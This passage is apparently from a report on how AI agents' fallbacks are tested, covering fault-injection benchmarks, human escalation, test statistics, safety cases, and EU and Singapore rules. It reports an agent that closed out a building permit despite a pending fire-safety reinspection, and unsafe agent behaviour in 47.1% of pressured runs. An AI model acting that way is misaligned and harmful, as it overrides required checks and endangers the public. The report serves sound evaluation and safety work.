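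| Safe resting state within 60 seconds | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Harm left behind | 6 duplicate payments, €14,000 in total |
| Needless stops | 35 of 700 (5%) |
| Handovers answered in time | 200 of 250 (80%) |

The 15 undetected exits also belong in the second row, because those runs never reached a resting state. Leaving them out would raise the result from 90% to 95%, and the fallback would look faster only because the monitor had missed the difficult cases. The company also needs to read the rows together, because an agent that stops at every step detects every exit but does no work.

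Harm has to be measured from the bank and ledger records, because an agent's final message can leave it out. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looked up the records for a building permit and found a fire-safety reinspection still pending. Two steps later, it moved the permit to final closeout. The paper's evaluation therefore covers the whole run, including each tool call. On average, the 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. This is not an estimate for ordinary use, because another model pressured the agents throughout.

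### Injecting the faults

In a typical test, software sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts each call. It can

- return an error without running the tool
- run the tool but alter the result
- run the tool and return an error anyway.

Chen and colleagues use the first two methods. Six of their nine faults produce a visible error: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, failed logins, malformed responses and changed data formats. The other three return partial, outdated or wrong data without an error. Each call has a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task and at most two in a row on the same tool. A task with six calls therefore has about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) of running without a fault.

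This test is deliberately severe, and a score under faults means little unless the developer also reports the fault rate. On a larger set of 402 retail tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 21.6% when 40% of calls could fail and 53.2% when only 5% could.

The design's most useful feature is that the researchers decide in advance which recovery can succeed. In one scenario the original tool still works, so the agent can retry. In another it stays blocked for the whole task, so the agent must switch to an equivalent tool. In a third, every route is blocked and the agent should escalate. When faults are purely random, by contrast, an agent that retries blindly may look sensible because the fault happened to clear.

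Performance fell under faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B written guidance during each task, with alternative tools, rules for recovery and statistics on how often recovery had worked. On the 402 tasks, its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training combined with the guidance raised it to 40.8%, with no measurable loss when the tools worked. The guidance raised success from 12.4% to 32.5% with timeouts, but success fell from 33.8% to 29.2% with factually wrong data. This fits the earlier evidence that agents handle visible errors much better than silent ones.

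*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. It covers five hazards: documentation that no longer matches the tool, calls garbled on the way to the tool, failures during execution, results in an unexpected format, and sources that conflict. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 72.7% of those with unexpected formats but only 28.3% of those with garbled calls. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are probably more out of date than the method.

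| | Chen and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | six visible, three silent | five kinds of hazard |
| Can the agent still complete the task? | yes, in the scored tests | yes, always |
| What counts as success | completing the task | the correct end state, or the correct answer in the final message |
| Credit for a safe stop | none | none |

Both benchmarks measure recovery, which is only part of a fallback. Chen and colleagues train on tasks that can no longer be completed but leave them out of the scored tests, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. They also did not reward stopping in training, since a model might learn to give up too early. The concern is reasonable, but a test can address it by mixing solvable and unsolvable tasks and counting both how often the model gives up on solvable ones and how often it fails to stop on unsolvable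 ones.

In an invented example, two agents each attempt 60 solvable tasks and 40 unsolvable ones. Agent A completes 30 and stops on the other 70. Agent B completes 35 and gives wrong answers to the other 65. B completes more tasks, but if a wrong answer is penalised ten times as heavily as a needless stop, A gets 30 penalty points for its 30 needless stops and B gets 650 for its wrong answers.

Neither scoring rule detects lasting harm well. An agent can pass ToolBench-X by stating the correct answer even if the end state is wrong. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a timeout always means that the tool did not run, so a blind retry never duplicates anything. The invoice agent's timeout at payment 83 was different because the bank might already have paid. To test for that, a developer has to let the tool run and then return an error anyway, as Mansoor and colleagues did in the simulator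 described earlier.

### Recovery or escalation?

A test that gives an agent credit for asking a person for help also has to record how much of the work the agent passes to that person. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) did this for 12 healthcare tasks, such as registering patients and delivering supplies. They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 five times each on every task, for a total of 120 runs. Each run had three stages, of light, medium and heavy difficulty. At each stage the agent learned of a new technical problem, a new problem with the patient and a new problem in the department, and any unresolved problems carried over from earlier stages.

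The researchers classified each plan by who would move the task forward. The counts below follow from their published totals.

| The agent's plan | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances the task alone | 110 | 9 | 0 |
| It advances the task with human support | 10 | 57 | 32 |
| Completing the core task depends on a person | 0 | 54 | 88 |

Between medium and heavy difficulty, the number of tasks a person had to complete or decide rose from 54 to 88, while requests for help rose only from 111 to 120. A test that counted only requests would miss the larger increase. Operators need the number of tasks to plan staffing, because supporting an agent and taking over its task can require very different amounts of time.

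The plans also left out information that the person would need. Under heavy difficulty, 62 of the agents' private assessments mentioned a limit on what the agent could do, but only 34 of the plans did. Of the 120 requests for help, 102 were urgent, so urgency would not help a small team decide which to answer first.

The agents only wrote plans, which nobody carried out. The classification records what each plan contained, not whether it suited the situation, so the study cannot show whether the agents escalated too early or too late. The three categories would still improve a fallback test, particularly if the tester also recorded how long each person spent on the task.

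### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs n independent fallback tests and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
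| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

300 fallback tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. If one test fails, the same bound requires 473 tests. Injecting exits from the validated conditions makes it practical to run this many tests, since an agent that leaves those conditions once in 500 runs would need about 150,000 runs to produce 300 exits naturally.

The bound doesn't hold if the developer reports only the batches of tests that the fallback passed. A fallback with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, but if the developer runs ten such batches, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 40%. The developer therefore has to count every batch, and restart the count after a repair or a change to a new model.

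The tests must be independent too. A developer who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 results, but if the scenario largely determines the outcome, the evidence is closer to that from 30 tests, for which the bound is 9.5%.

The largest limitation is that the bound covers only the tested mix of faults. If the 300 tests consist of 50 for each of six kinds, the bound for any one kind is 5.8%, and that is the relevant figure on a day when a single kind dominates. For a kind that nobody tested, the data set no bound at all. If such faults make up 10% of the exits in real use, the failure rate could be as high as

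0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 100% ≈ 11%.

More tests of the same six kinds would barely change this result. The developer would do better to look for the missing 10%.

### A safety case for the fallback

Statistics cannot establish that the list of faults is complete or that the test resembles real use. The developer has to argue for those points, usually in a safety case, which the new UN vehicle rules also require. The model from driving is UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Under UL 4600, the safety case must address a long list of hazards and common mistakes, and an independent assessor reviews it. The developer must also choose indicators to measure in service that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. The standard does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles, and it is voluntary unless a regulator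 or a contract requires it.

The main claim for the invoice agent might be that whenever the agent leaves its validated conditions, it reaches a safe resting state before the company suffers a serious loss. That claim depends on at least six others.

| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of exits covers those that matter | hazard analysis, incident reports, logs | an incident of a kind not on the list |
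| The monitor detects each exit in time | injected faults of every listed kind, with times | a silent fault that does harm before any alarm |
| The fallback can run when the agent cannot | tests with the agent's account or network disabled | one fault that stops both |
| The fallback ends in a safe resting state | bank and ledger records after each test | a payment whose outcome nobody has established |
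| The default is safe if nobody answers | tests with no approver, and with 100 requests at once | a payment deadline that passes before the default takes effect |
| The evidence still applies | version records, measurements in service | a new model or bank interface without new tests |

The first claim is usually the hardest to support. In the Cruise collision, no component had failed when the car began to drag the pedestrian, so even good evidence about broken components would not have covered the event. The argument also weakens with each added claim. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the six claims, the lower bound used earlier for the three layers gives only 70% confidence that all six are true.

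A developer who wants to release a product has an incentive to write a persuasive case, and readers can overlook a missing claim in a long one. Indicators help because they can show after release that the case is wrong. For the fourth claim, the company could count payments that still have no recorded outcome ten minutes after a fallback. Even one such payment would mean the claim is false as written.

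### What the EU and Singapore require

The EU's AI Act regulates fallback only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, or products and safety components covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably belongs to neither group, so the provisions below would not bind its developer.

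The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This is a stronger duty than providing an off switch, because the state after the stop matters. But it depends on a person noticing the problem and pressing the button, and the Act does not define "safe state". A developer could argue that an agent is in a safe state once it has stopped acting, even if it has charged a customer without placing the order.

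Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore one way to meet the requirement, but it is not compulsory.

The Act comes closest to addressing operation outside validated conditions in a recital. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans only as an example of a technical solution. These plans are mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation after certain anomalies or "outside certain predetermined boundaries".

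Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most systems already in use when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also includes agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this adds no duty on fallback.

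Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a framework specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses any organisation that deploys them. The framework provides guidance and recommends measures, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), so it creates no binding duty of its own.

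IMDA's advice is more detailed than the EU's articles. It recommends testing how agents respond to errors and edge cases, testing whole workflows, and repeating the tests to find rare behaviour. Once an agent is in use, a serious alert may require halting it pending human review. For a catastrophic malfunction, organisations should consider "termination and fallback solutions". A new model or a modified tool should trigger a review. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and very short response times may mean that people aren't really checking the actions.

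| Text | Status | What it provides for | The state after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | a person can stop the system | must be "safe", which the Act does not define |
| AI Act, Article 15 | binding from the same dates | resilience to faults, with fail-safe plans as an option | not specified |
| AI Act, Recital 75 | aid to interpretation | safe interruption outside set boundaries, as an example | not specified |
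| Singapore's framework | advice | tests, alerts, halting and escalation | no criteria in its advice on halting |

The missing criteria matter most for one of IMDA's better recommendations, to deny actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. This works well for an agent that is about to start a payment. But if the agent has already charged a customer, the same rule could block both the order and the refund. The organisation would have to approve the refund in advance as part of the fallback and test it with every supervisor unreachable.
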